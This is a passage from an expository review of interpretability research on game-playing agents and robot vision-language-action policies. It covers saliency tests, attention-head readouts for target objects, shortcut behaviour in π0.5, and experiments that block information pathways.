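Atrey and colleagues made such claims testable by putting them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then used versions of the games in which a researcher can change the state of play directly, for example by moving an object. Unlike blurring, this produces a proper game frame. They trained agents on two games and tested three hypotheses, using blurring, gradients and the masking of whole objects to make the saliency maps.

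In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular idea that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the bricks when the researchers shifted them sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and grew when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency evidently depended on where things were on the screen, which is evidence against the tunnel explanation. The map may still have correctly shown that this network is especially sensitive to one part of the picture.

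The other two tests used Amidar, a game where the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting it down from 3,000. These changes worsened the agent's results by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time stayed much the same. With whole-object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The score did matter to the agent, as the map indicated, but its brightness was a poor guide to how badly each change would disrupt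 the agent's play.

In the saliency maps for Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The blur-based maps showed this tendency weakly in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. In Kim and colleagues' work with the robot and the drawer, a relationship that looked solid in ordinary runs also weakened once they moved one thing and kept the other fixed.

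Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations by themselves. They stress that their contribution is the method of testing. Because they studied agents for only two games, they can't show how often such explanations fail.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and made the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced much the same maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects. Those maps looked convincing because people recognise the objects in them, but they can't show what a network uses if they hardly change when its training is erased.

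### Saliency that matched behaviour

Saliency has worked better in studies that defined the objects in advance, averaged over many frames and then tested the agents' behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use "attention" to mean saliency rather than attention weights. They added up the saliency on each type of object over 50 frames and tracked each type's share during training. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

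Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. The saliency shares had correctly indicated which agents would fail in an altered game, even though the QR-DQN agents had scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents in the normal game.

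A second experiment comes closer to predicting the next target. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with different rewards, then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either of two balls but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. But each share is averaged over a fixed set of frames, so it describes an agent's general preference and can't show which ball the agent will choose in a particular trial. The preferences also came from the rewards, so someone who knew the reward rules might have predicted them without looking inside the network.

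Researchers edited the network of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They first traced which features in a hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and found one that responded to buzzsaws, which the player has to dodge. They then changed the weights so that later layers no longer received this feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while losses to enemies hardly changed, so the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. It wasn't the only thing that helped, because the original agent lost even more levels to buzzsaws, 32 percent, when the researchers made them invisible.

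The CoinRun researchers could interpret most features only in agents trained on many different levels. With only 100 training levels, the features tended to respond to irrelevant parts of the background. Atari games are much less varied than CoinRun, which may be part of why Atrey and colleagues' explanations in terms of tunnels and nearby enemies failed.

### A robot policy that changed while its attention did not

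Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compared attention weights with a direct measure of influence in π0.5. They painted the target object over with the picture's average colour and recorded how much the hidden activations that lead to the action changed:

‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

They call this ratio object awareness. In π0.5 it rose from the early to the middle layers, then fell in the late ones, so the target's influence partly faded before the network produced a movement.

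STAR is an attempt to prevent this fading without retraining. Each layer *k* normally adds an update Δhₖ to the activations. In the last third of the layers, STAR adds a running average instead:

mₖ = β mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) Δhₖ

Part of each earlier update thus carries over into the later layers. For π0.5, β ranges from 0.25 to 0.55. It is higher when the arm moves steadily and lower when it turns or changes speed, so that STAR interferes less during delicate movements.

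In layer 18, STAR raised object awareness from 0.056 to 0.087. Zhao and colleagues also masked scattered pixels and background areas of about the same size as the object. Masking the object had about twice the effect of these control masks with STAR, compared with 1.8 times without it, so STAR didn't simply make the network more sensitive to any damage to the picture. A gradient-based saliency map also attributed more influence to the target with STAR. But the attention maps from three late layers looked much the same with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the target stayed close to its original level across the layers. Zhao and colleagues plot these shares but don't give a number for the remaining difference.

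The robot's performance improved, but unevenly. LIBERO-PRO is a harder version of LIBERO that changes the tasks in five ways, such as rewording the instructions or rearranging the objects. π0.5's average success rose only from 48.2 to 50.1 percent. Almost all of the gain came from tasks with a new target, action or goal, where success rose from 6.8 to 18.8 percent. Success fell slightly on three of the other four kinds of change. On a real robot, STAR succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the unmodified policy in 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

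Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the policy's improvement is also uncertain. If carrying information about the object into the late layers were enough, a constant β should help too. In tests with OpenVLA on simulated tasks, the unmodified policy succeeded 30.3 percent of the time. Constant values of β barely changed that, giving 30.3 to 31.6 percent, while the varying β gave 36.0 percent.

Attention on the target barely changed even though the policy did. This matters most for the tasks with a new target, action or goal, where a policy has to depart from what it learned to do in a familiar scene. Success on those tasks nearly tripled. However, Zhao and colleagues measured attention for whole layers and across the whole benchmark, so an individual head may still have followed the change on those tasks.

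## When does attention pick out the object a robot is about to reach for?

Averaging attention over many heads can hide a single head that follows the target closely. *PosA-VLA* (2025) examines a robot policy whose last-layer attention, averaged over all heads, spread almost evenly across the scene. Park and colleagues looked at the heads of π0.5 one at a time and report that a few reliably locate the object the policy is about to approach. They built their collision filter on one of these heads. Their work is the strongest case so far for reading a robot's next target from attention.

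### From one head to a named object

To choose the head, Park and colleagues ran π0.5 for one episode on each of four simulated tasks and recorded the attention of every head. A separate filter, which had access to the simulator's true object positions, kept the arm from hitting anything. They scored each head by the average share of its attention on the relevant object, which was the object to pick up while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing.

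Head 3 in layer 12 had the highest score. Layer 12 also had the highest average score, followed by layer 8. The wrist camera showed the same pattern more weakly, possibly because the target is often out of its view until the gripper gets close. All four tasks came from one group, but Park and colleagues used the same head for the other three groups too.

The readout needs an outline of each object in the picture. The filter represents every object as an ellipsoid, tracks it with a segmentation model, and projects the ellipsoid onto the image. It then divides the head's attention among the objects:

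mᵢ = Σₚ A(p) · cᵢ(p)

Here A(p) is the attention on image patch *p*, and cᵢ(p) is the fraction of that patch that object *i* covers. If the bowl covers half a patch, it gets half of that patch's attention. The objects' outlines can overlap, so an object partly hidden behind another still gets its share of the attention.

Attention in a single frame is noisy, so the readout adds up each object's attention over the last *K* frames. It then divides by the area the object covered in those frames:

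dᵢ = Σ mᵢ / Σ areaᵢ

Without this division, a large or nearby object could score highest just by covering more patches. The readout selects the object with the highest density *d* only if it leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin δ. Otherwise it selects none, and the filter treats every object as an obstacle. Park and colleagues set *K* and δ by trial and don't report the values.

Suppose the scene contains a tray, a bowl and a bottle, and the readout uses five frames. With invented numbers, the totals might be:

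| Object | Attention | Area in patches | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 1.80 | 120 | 0.015 |
| Bowl | 1.20 | 30 | 0.040 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 25 | 0.010 |

The tray has the most attention, but the bowl has the highest density. If δ is 0.01, the bowl's lead of 0.025 is large enough, so the filter lets the gripper approach the bowl and keeps it away from the tray and the bottle. If the bowl's attention then falls to 0.90 and the bottle's rises to 0.60, their densities become 0.030 and 0.024, and the lead of 0.006 is too small. The filter then selects no target and keeps the gripper away from all three objects until the lead is large enough again.

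### Collisions and completed tasks

Park and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, and ran 50 episodes per task. *VLSA* (2025) describes an earlier filter that uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, to identify which objects are in the way. Such a model is too slow to run at every step, so the comparison filter imitates one that runs it only once, by getting the obstacle's true position at the start of the episode and never updating it.

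The percentage of episodes with a collision was as follows, with the attention-based filter first and the fixed filter second:

| Task group | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 32.5 / 26.0 | 27.0 / 34.5 | 29.0 / 62.0 |
| Object | 6.5 / 4.0 | 17.5 / 11.0 | 14.0 / 50.0 |
| Goal | 10.0 / 9.0 | 41.0 / 36.0 | 30.5 / 90.5 |
| Long | 45.5 / 32.0 | 39.5 / 14.0 | 34.0 / 80.5 |

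When obstacles were moving, the robot collided with something in 27 percent of episodes on average with the attention-based filter, compared with 71 percent with the fixed filter and 76 percent with no filter. It finished the task without a collision in 56 percent of episodes with the attention-based filter, compared with 26 percent with the fixed filter.

When the obstacles stood still, the fixed filter usually did better, with fewer collisions in seven of the eight comparisons and more collision-free successes in six. The attention-based filter did worst on the long, multi-step tasks. With an obstacle in the path, it succeeded without a collision in only 24.0 percent of episodes, compared with 42.5 percent for the fixed filter. At every level of difficulty, it also completed fewer of the long tasks than the unfiltered policy.

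These results are evidence of the readout's accuracy because, when the head picks out the wrong object, the filter lets the gripper hit that object and blocks it from reaching the right one. The fixed filter never has to identify the target. The attention-based filter performed fairly close to the fixed filter on most of the static tasks, which suggests that the head picked out a suitable object much of the time.

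However, Park and colleagues don't report how often the gripper went for the named object. The collision rates can't substitute for that figure, because the filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things, and the tracker sometimes confuses objects. The experiments also can't separate the head's contribution from that of tracking, because they don't include a filter that tracks everything in the same way but takes the target from the written instruction.

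### Early attention and later success

Park and colleagues also recorded the head's attention in 80 episodes of the long tasks without using it to steer the arm. The robot succeeded in 44 and failed in 36. Averaged over the whole episode, the density of attention on the current target separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.70. For the early part alone, the AUC rose to 0.89 for density and was 0.93 for the share of attention, which isn't divided by area. The early part ended when the robot picked up the first object or after a third of the episode, whichever came first.

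In the same early period, attention on the destination predicted success with an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. This suggests that attention on the target in particular matters, since a head that simply became more focused in successful runs might have shown a similar relationship for both objects. The head may still have attended to the destination, but the amount of attention there was unrelated to success.

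With 80 episodes, an AUC of 0.89 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction, so the gain over 0.70 is probably real. But the episodes come from several tasks, and Park and colleagues don't break the result down by task. If one task has an easily visible target and is also easy to complete, the pooled AUC will be high even if attention doesn't predict which attempts at that task will fail. Other internal signals may also work better than attention. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla compared attention summaries from π0.5 with probes on its activations, and the confidence of a probe for the direction of movement did better in their analysis.

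An AUC for predicting success also doesn't measure how well the head predicts the next target. The arm can fail by reaching for the right object and dropping it, or by reaching for the wrong one. Only the second kind of failure would test whether the head tracks the object the arm reaches for, and the analysis doesn't separate the two.

### Why a few heads can be enough

VLAs usually start out as vision-language models, and research on those models makes it more plausible that one head out of so many could identify the target and that four episodes could be enough to find that head.

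In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that locate the object a phrase describes. They kept a head if a large share of its attention from the phrase's last word fell on the image rather than the text, and if the high-attention patches formed compact clusters. They repeated this for 1,000 pictures and ranked the heads by how often their clusters were among the ten most compact. The method doesn't use the object's true location, whereas Park and colleagues needed to know which object each task called for.

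Three of these "localization heads" were enough to draw a box around the described object. With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the box was correct for 86.5 percent of the phrases in a standard test, compared with 87.0 percent for a similar model trained specifically to draw boxes. Across ten models, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 67.1 percent with three heads to 58.9 percent with five. Choosing the most compact heads separately for each picture also gave worse results, because a head can focus sharply on something irrelevant.

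Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested whether models need such heads. When they switched off 20 of them, about 2 percent of all heads in the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy at locating objects fell to about 7 percent, compared with 86 percent when they switched off 20 random heads. The model still produced properly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places. Switching off localization heads did less damage. The most important heads were those that attended to the object while the model was producing its answer, rather than while it was reading the question. This supports Park and colleagues' decision to read the attention of the action tokens, the robot's counterpart to an answer. Five to ten examples were enough to find nearly the same heads as 200 examples, which makes choosing a head from four episodes less risky than it may seem.

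In these experiments, the question specifies the object. When a model describes a whole scene, it has to select what to mention next. Gandikota and Bau (2026) studied this in *Gaze Heads*, using six-panel comic strips. They found 100 heads, out of 1,152, whose attention moves from panel to panel along with the description. When they forced these heads to attend to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time, against a chance level of 16.7 percent. Forcing random heads to do the same didn't redirect the answer. The gaze heads therefore control what this model describes. They overlap little with the localization heads, so different selection methods can find quite different heads that attend to the object.

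Yet the gaze heads don't seem to make the choice. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a model a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as which letter was inside the star. They found 16 heads that match the requested shape to a panel while the model is still processing the question. When they replaced the output of these heads with output from a run with a different question and image, the model gave the letter in the panel that had been correct in that other run 85.9 percent of the time. Other heads pass the panel's location on to the point where the answer begins, and the gaze heads read the letter only after that. Land and Hayhoe described a similar order in people, who seem to select an object before their eyes move to it.

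If π0.5 works like this, a head such as layer 12, head 3 would reveal a choice already computed in earlier heads. Shi and colleagues found some support for this by blocking attention between groups of tokens in π0.5. When the action tokens could not attend to the image tokens, success fell to between 0 and 4 percent on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. When the action tokens could not attend to the instruction, success stayed above 96 percent on three groups but fell from 93.5 to 39.0 percent on the long tasks.

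The instruction still mattered, because the image tokens already carried information from it. When Shi and colleagues also blocked the exchange between the image and the instruction, success on LIBERO-Goal, where the objects alone don't reveal the task, fell from 96.0 to 11.5 percent. It appears that the instruction first marks the relevant parts of the image and the action tokens then attend to those parts. That would explain how a head that attends only to image patches can pick out the requested object. But these experiments blocked every head at once, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether redirecting the attention of the head they studied would redirect the arm, so that head might control the reach or only correlate with it.

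### Does attention move before the arm?

Shi and colleagues tracked the attention of π0.5's action tokens during two-part tasks, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it. They split each run into two halves of equal length. The tokens attended more to the stove in the first half and more to the moka pot in the second.

The match score compares the brightest tenth of the image patches with the patches that the object covers. It is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either set. π0.5 scored 0.14 for the object alone and 0.22 for the robot and object together, while OpenVLA scored 0.15 and 0.20.

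These low scores are partly a result of the measure. A picture of 256 patches has about 26 in its brightest tenth, so an object that covers five patches can score no more than 5/26, or 0.19, even if all five are among the brightest. Adding the robot to the region makes it larger and can raise this limit. Still, *LiLa-WAM* (2026) also found that action tokens attended more to the robot's arm and gripper, while a separate token that carries information about the whole task attended more to the objects and the place to put them.

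Attention predicts the next subgoal if it jumps to the moka pot while the gripper is still at the stove, but it gives no warning if it stays near the gripper and reaches the pot when the gripper does. Either pattern would produce the shift that Shi and colleagues observed, because they compared only the two halves of a run and didn't time the shift against the arm's movement.

Researchers could measure when attention picks out the object the way they already time human gaze. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) reports where people looked while demonstrating tasks on a robot. When they cleared a table, their gaze settled on the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the gripper closed, and on the place to put it 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened. The analysis detected the gripper events automatically and located the objects without using the gaze data. The same procedure would work for an attention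 head, though the start of the arm's turn towards the new object would be a stricter reference point than the grasp.

*Rewiring Semantics, Dynamics, and Control* (2026) compares a robot policy's attention before and after events such as first contact and grasping, in 300 simulated runs. It shows that attention changes around these events, but it divides attention by type of input, such as the planned actions or a prediction of how the scene will change, rather than by object. The results therefore don't show whether attention moves to the next object in advance.

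Park and colleagues' readout probably lags behind changes in the robot's target. They scored attention heads on the object that mattered at that moment, so a head that attended to the destination before the grasp would have scored lower. The readout also sums attention over several frames, so it changes only once attention to the new target outweighs attention to the old one. In their timing tests, π0.5 produced eight actions per run of the network, at 20 actions a second, so a new attention map arrived only every 0.4 seconds.

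The early-attention result shows that the head carries some information about the outcome before the first grasp. But that period includes the reach, when an observer could often see where the arm was going.

### The request or the intention

The method's main weakness is that Park and colleagues chose the attention head using runs where the requested object, the usual object and the object the robot went for were normally the same. A head would have scored about the same whichever of the three it picked out.

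Park and colleagues describe the head as locating the object "the policy intends to approach", but conclude from the 80 episodes that it is specific to the "commanded object". Changing the instruction and watching attention move isn't enough to show whether a head tracks what the policy intends or what it was told, because attention would move in either case. In *NeuroVLA* (2026), for instance, a policy attended to a wine bottle when told to put it on a cabinet, and to a drawer handle when told to open the drawer.

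The 80 episodes do count against the simplest version of the request theory. Every episode had an instruction, so a head that always marked the requested object would have attended to it equally in failures and successes, but it attended less in the failures. The policy may have been going for something else, with the head attending to that instead. Or the policy may have had trouble finding the requested object, perhaps because an obstacle partly hid it, which reduced the attention and impaired the reach. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing where the attention and the arm went in the 36 failures, and Park and colleagues report neither.

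*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) selects heads in π0.5 by how well they predict movement. For each head, the method finds moments in other demonstrations when the head's output was similar, averages the actions taken then, and compares that average with the actual action. A head that encodes only the request could still score well, because in a demonstration the arm follows the instruction. The probe in *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, which predicts the grasp target from hidden activations, has the same limitation because it was trained on successful runs.

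Researchers could instead choose the attention head using runs where the arm goes for something other than the requested object, scoring each head by its attention to the object the gripper closes on. Tests that change the instruction or move the object, such as those by Jiang et al. and Zhang et al., already produce many such runs with π0.5.

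## Why does the arm sometimes go somewhere other than where attention points?

Robot policies often reach for the place where an object usually stands, even after someone has moved it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this by altering the LIBERO tasks, in which objects normally start almost exactly where they stood in the training demonstrations. One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. With alphabet soup in the bottle's usual place, the arm picked up the soup, and with nothing there, it closed its gripper on air. The arm also made nearly the usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

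These are single illustrated runs, but the success rates are consistent with them. After Zhou and colleagues rearranged the objects in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0's successor, π0.5, succeeded in 38 percent of episodes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies mostly replay memorised movements. But a failed reach doesn't show whether the network lost track of the object or located it and sent the arm elsewhere. If the network lost track of the object, its attention may stay on the usual place and correctly predict where the arm will go. If it located the object, its attention will point to the object and the prediction will be wrong.

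### Following the scene or following the instruction

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's usual place in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the usual place in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42, or 28 if we exclude the cases that habit could explain.

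An arm that returns to the usual place could be responding to the scene or to the instruction, since both point there. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues left the scene alone and requested a different object in it. They chose combinations in which the scene's usual target, the requested object and the requested object's own usual place were in three different locations. The gripper first closed at these locations in the following percentages of episodes:

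| Policy | Scene's usual target | Requested object's usual place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly did what they had learned to do in that scene, whatever the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut. The three π policies responded to the instruction, but they used it to choose a familiar location, which now held a different object. This is the instruction shortcut.

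Both shortcuts make the arm's movements easy to predict without looking inside the network. A list of each object's usual place would almost always have predicted where π0 sent the arm, and a list of each scene's usual target would always have predicted where OpenVLA-OFT sent it.

### Attention on an object the arm doesn't reach

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether attention from the object's name followed the object when it moved. In π0.5 it did. Averaged over nine objects, attention from the name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 1.3 times on the same patches when the instruction named another object. In the four other policies they measured, attention from the correct name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

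π0.5's attention also followed a changed request. In the scenes from the table, the name's attention was typically 4.5 times the image average on the requested object, 2.3 times on whatever stood at that object's usual place, and about average on the scene's usual target. A readout that chose the location with the most attention would typically have named the requested object, and the gripper closed on that object in 2 of 200 episodes.

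The three π policies all started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also follows a moved object. π0.5 kept this ability through its robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it before they trained on LIBERO. *A3-VLA* (2026) shows a similar problem in a card-picking task, where attention from the instruction missed the relevant part of the picture in both π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. Extra training that drew attention towards the objects the robot handled raised π0's average success on five groups of tasks from 47 to 64 percent. That training also brought the network's representation of those objects closer to its representation of the instruction, so the change in attention may not explain all of the improvement.

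The arm can therefore return to the usual place whether or not the policy has located the object. Attention from the object's name helps to tell these cases apart, but it doesn't show where the arm will go.

### Blocking the routes from instruction to action

Shi and colleagues' experiments suggested that the instruction reaches π0.5's action tokens through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this route the grounding pathway, because it can connect a name to an object in the picture. The action tokens can also attend to the instruction itself, which is the direct pathway.

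The researchers blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and head, without changing the picture or the instruction. They ran 200 episodes per condition with moved objects and used the stricter count. The last column gives the action tokens' attention to the moved object as a multiple of its value with nothing blocked:

| Route blocked | Closed on moved object | Closed at usual place | Attention to moved object |
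|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 1.00 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 0.54 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 1.04 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | not reported |

Blocking the grounding pathway roughly halved attention to the moved object and eliminated reaches to it. π0.5 was therefore using the object's location in the image to guide its reach, at least in the episodes where it succeeded. Without Zhang and colleagues' other results, attention would look like a good guide to where the arm will go.

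Blocking the direct pathway shows more about how well attention works as a readout. The arm then reached the moved object in 64 episodes instead of 29 and completed the task in 81 instead of 15, but the action tokens' attention to the object barely changed. Someone watching only that attention would hardly have noticed the improvement. The influence that drew the arm away came from the instruction tokens, which a map of attention over the image leaves out.

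The attention figures come from the first time the network ran in each episode, so they would miss any shift in attention later in the reach. They are also averaged over all layers and heads, so a single head, such as the one in Park and colleagues' collision filter, might have changed along with the arm's destination without showing up in the average.

Late shifts in attention may reflect where the gripper already is. Zhang and colleagues found that attention from an object's name to the object stayed high however far away the gripper was, while attention from the action tokens weakened as the gripper got further away, especially in the wrist camera's picture. Consistent with this, π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those moved further. The policy may use what it sees near the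 gripper to adjust a familiar movement, but not to redirect the arm to a distant place.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict between the two pathways, because either one usually leads to the right place when the object hasn't moved. With every object in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, and in 213 of a separate 250 episodes with the grounding pathway blocked. A readout that follows only one pathway can therefore score very well on familiar scenes.

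To find out what the direct pathway carries, Zhang and colleagues gave the action tokens one instruction and the image tokens another. In the orange juice task, the action tokens received an instruction for a second object. The gripper then closed at that object's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none when the action tokens received the original instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went there in all 50 episodes if the action tokens received the second object's instruction, and in 30 if they received none. The direct pathway can evidently carry a learned association between a name and a place, though this test covered only two tasks. The pathways also aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image.

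The researchers turned the result into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 builds each movement from random noise in ten small steps, following a predicted direction of change *v*. The method replaces this with

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in *v* from image tokens attending to the object names, and v_d is the change from action tokens attending to the instruction. Across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 percent.

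Attention from the name predicted which objects the correction would help with. For four of the five objects compared, attention from the name was highest on the right object, and the correction added 21 to 36 reaches per 50 episodes for each. For the fifth, the BBQ sauce, attention was not highest on the right object, and the correction added no reaches. So for π0.5, attention from the name was a better predictor of what the policy could reach with the correction than of what it would reach without it.

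### What a probe for the requested object forecasts

Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap with linear probes. They tested π0.5, the VLA GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. In simulated trials with a changed instruction, the models still went for the original object between 86.5 percent (π0.5) and 98.3 percent (FastWAM) of the time. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8 percent of trials and the requested one in 10.8 percent.

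The policies did respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 98.0 to 11.7 percent. On LIBERO-Object, where the scene normally indicates the target, success fell only to 64.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues' example with random letters came from a task of this second type, so it is weak evidence of how π0.5 behaves when a scene allows several goals.

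The probe that identified the requested object so accurately took as input the hidden activations averaged over the instruction tokens. It did equally well on versions of π0.5 and GR00T that had not yet been trained on these tasks, as expected, since one of the tokens is the object's name and the probe only has to recognise a word. Its accuracy still shows that the network had not erased the name from these tokens.

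A probe that correctly identifies the request predicts the arm's behaviour no better than assuming the arm will follow the instruction. In trials where the instruction was changed, that assumption was right 13 percent of the time for π0.5 and about 1 percent for GR00T. High confidence would not make the prediction more reliable, because the probe would be confident about the request.

A second probe on the same activations also identified the scene almost perfectly. Combined with a list of each scene's usual object, it would have forecast most of the arm's choices in these trials. But the scene can be identified from the camera image without a probe, and predicting the usual object would have been right about π0.5 in only 18 percent of episodes in Zhang and colleagues' changed-request scenes. A probe meant to forecast behaviour therefore needs testing in scenes where the request, the scene's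 usual target and the requested object's usual place all lead to different locations.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports another case of information that a probe can read but the policy doesn't act on. In every language-driven model tested, a probe could tell different types of instruction apart with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

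Jiang and colleagues investigated why the instruction had so little effect. Using attention weights multiplied by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, they estimated that instruction tokens supplied 26 to 28 percent of what π0.5's action tokens received through attention on LIBERO. They regard this as a weak contribution, but its size doesn't show which direction it moves the arm. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it can still be decisive, because blocking the action tokens' access to the instruction changed where the arm went in many episodes.

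Before training on the robot tasks, the instruction tokens' activations differed mainly according to the object named. Training made them differ more according to the scene, although a probe could still recover the object's name. This fits the arm's preference for the scene's usual target, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it causes the preference.

### Why two studies disagree about π0.5

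Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly follows the scene when asked for a different object, but Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly goes to the requested object's usual place. Both teams used LIBERO-Object, and Zhang and colleagues' five scenes are among Jiang and colleagues' ten.

The layout of LIBERO-Object explains part of the difference. In the training demonstrations, the requested object is always in one of two places. The distances that Zhang and colleagues list imply that alphabet soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding share one place, and the other five objects share the other. In 20 of the 50 combinations of scene and substitute request that Jiang and colleagues list, the requested object has the same usual place as the scene's original target. In those cases, an arm that followed the instruction shortcut would reach the original target, and Jiang and colleagues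 would count it as going for that target. Zhang and colleagues left such combinations out.

This overlap is too small to account for the whole gap. Suppose π0.5 always went to the shared place in those 20 combinations, and followed the scene in 18 percent of trials in the other 30, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. With equal numbers of trials, it would go for the original target about 51 percent of the time:

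(20 + 0.18 × 30) / 50 ≈ 0.51

The observed figure was 86.5 percent.

The studies also scored the arm's choice differently. Jiang and colleagues counted the object the arm approached, while Zhang and colleagues counted the object it closed on, which could be a different one. But π0.5 went on to complete the original task in 69.5 percent of Jiang and colleagues' trials, so scoring is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap.

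The two groups may have tested different versions of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released version for LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues used the same public code, but say only that each of their models was trained on all of LIBERO and that they trained one themselves when no public version existed. Both versions scored about 98 percent on the ordinary LIBERO-Object tasks, but they could still have learned different shortcuts. This seems the most likely remaining explanation. Running one version on all 50 combinations and recording where the gripper closes would test it.

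The studies do agree that π0.5 seldom reaches the requested object. On LIBERO-PRO's ten changed requests for LIBERO-Object, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 13.0 percent (65 reaches), the same rate that Jiang and colleagues found. Fifty of the 65 came from a single task in which the requested soup apparently already stood at its usual place. Even when π0.5 reaches the right object, it may therefore be repeating a habitual movement more than following the request.

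The disagreement about attention is easier to resolve, because the one case Jiang and colleagues use as an illustration is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attention in π0.5 usually follows the request. In that case, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce. BBQ sauce was also the object whose name failed to direct attention to the right place in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The tomato sauce was where the BBQ sauce usually stands, so the attention could reflect confusion between the two sauces or a tendency to attend to that place.

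### Copying activations from one run into another

Blocking a route shows whether the arm depends on it. Copying activations from one run into another, known as activation patching, can show what those activations specify. Swann and colleagues used it in the banana and apple experiment, as part of a larger study of π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They measured how far each patch redirected the planned movement:

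E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

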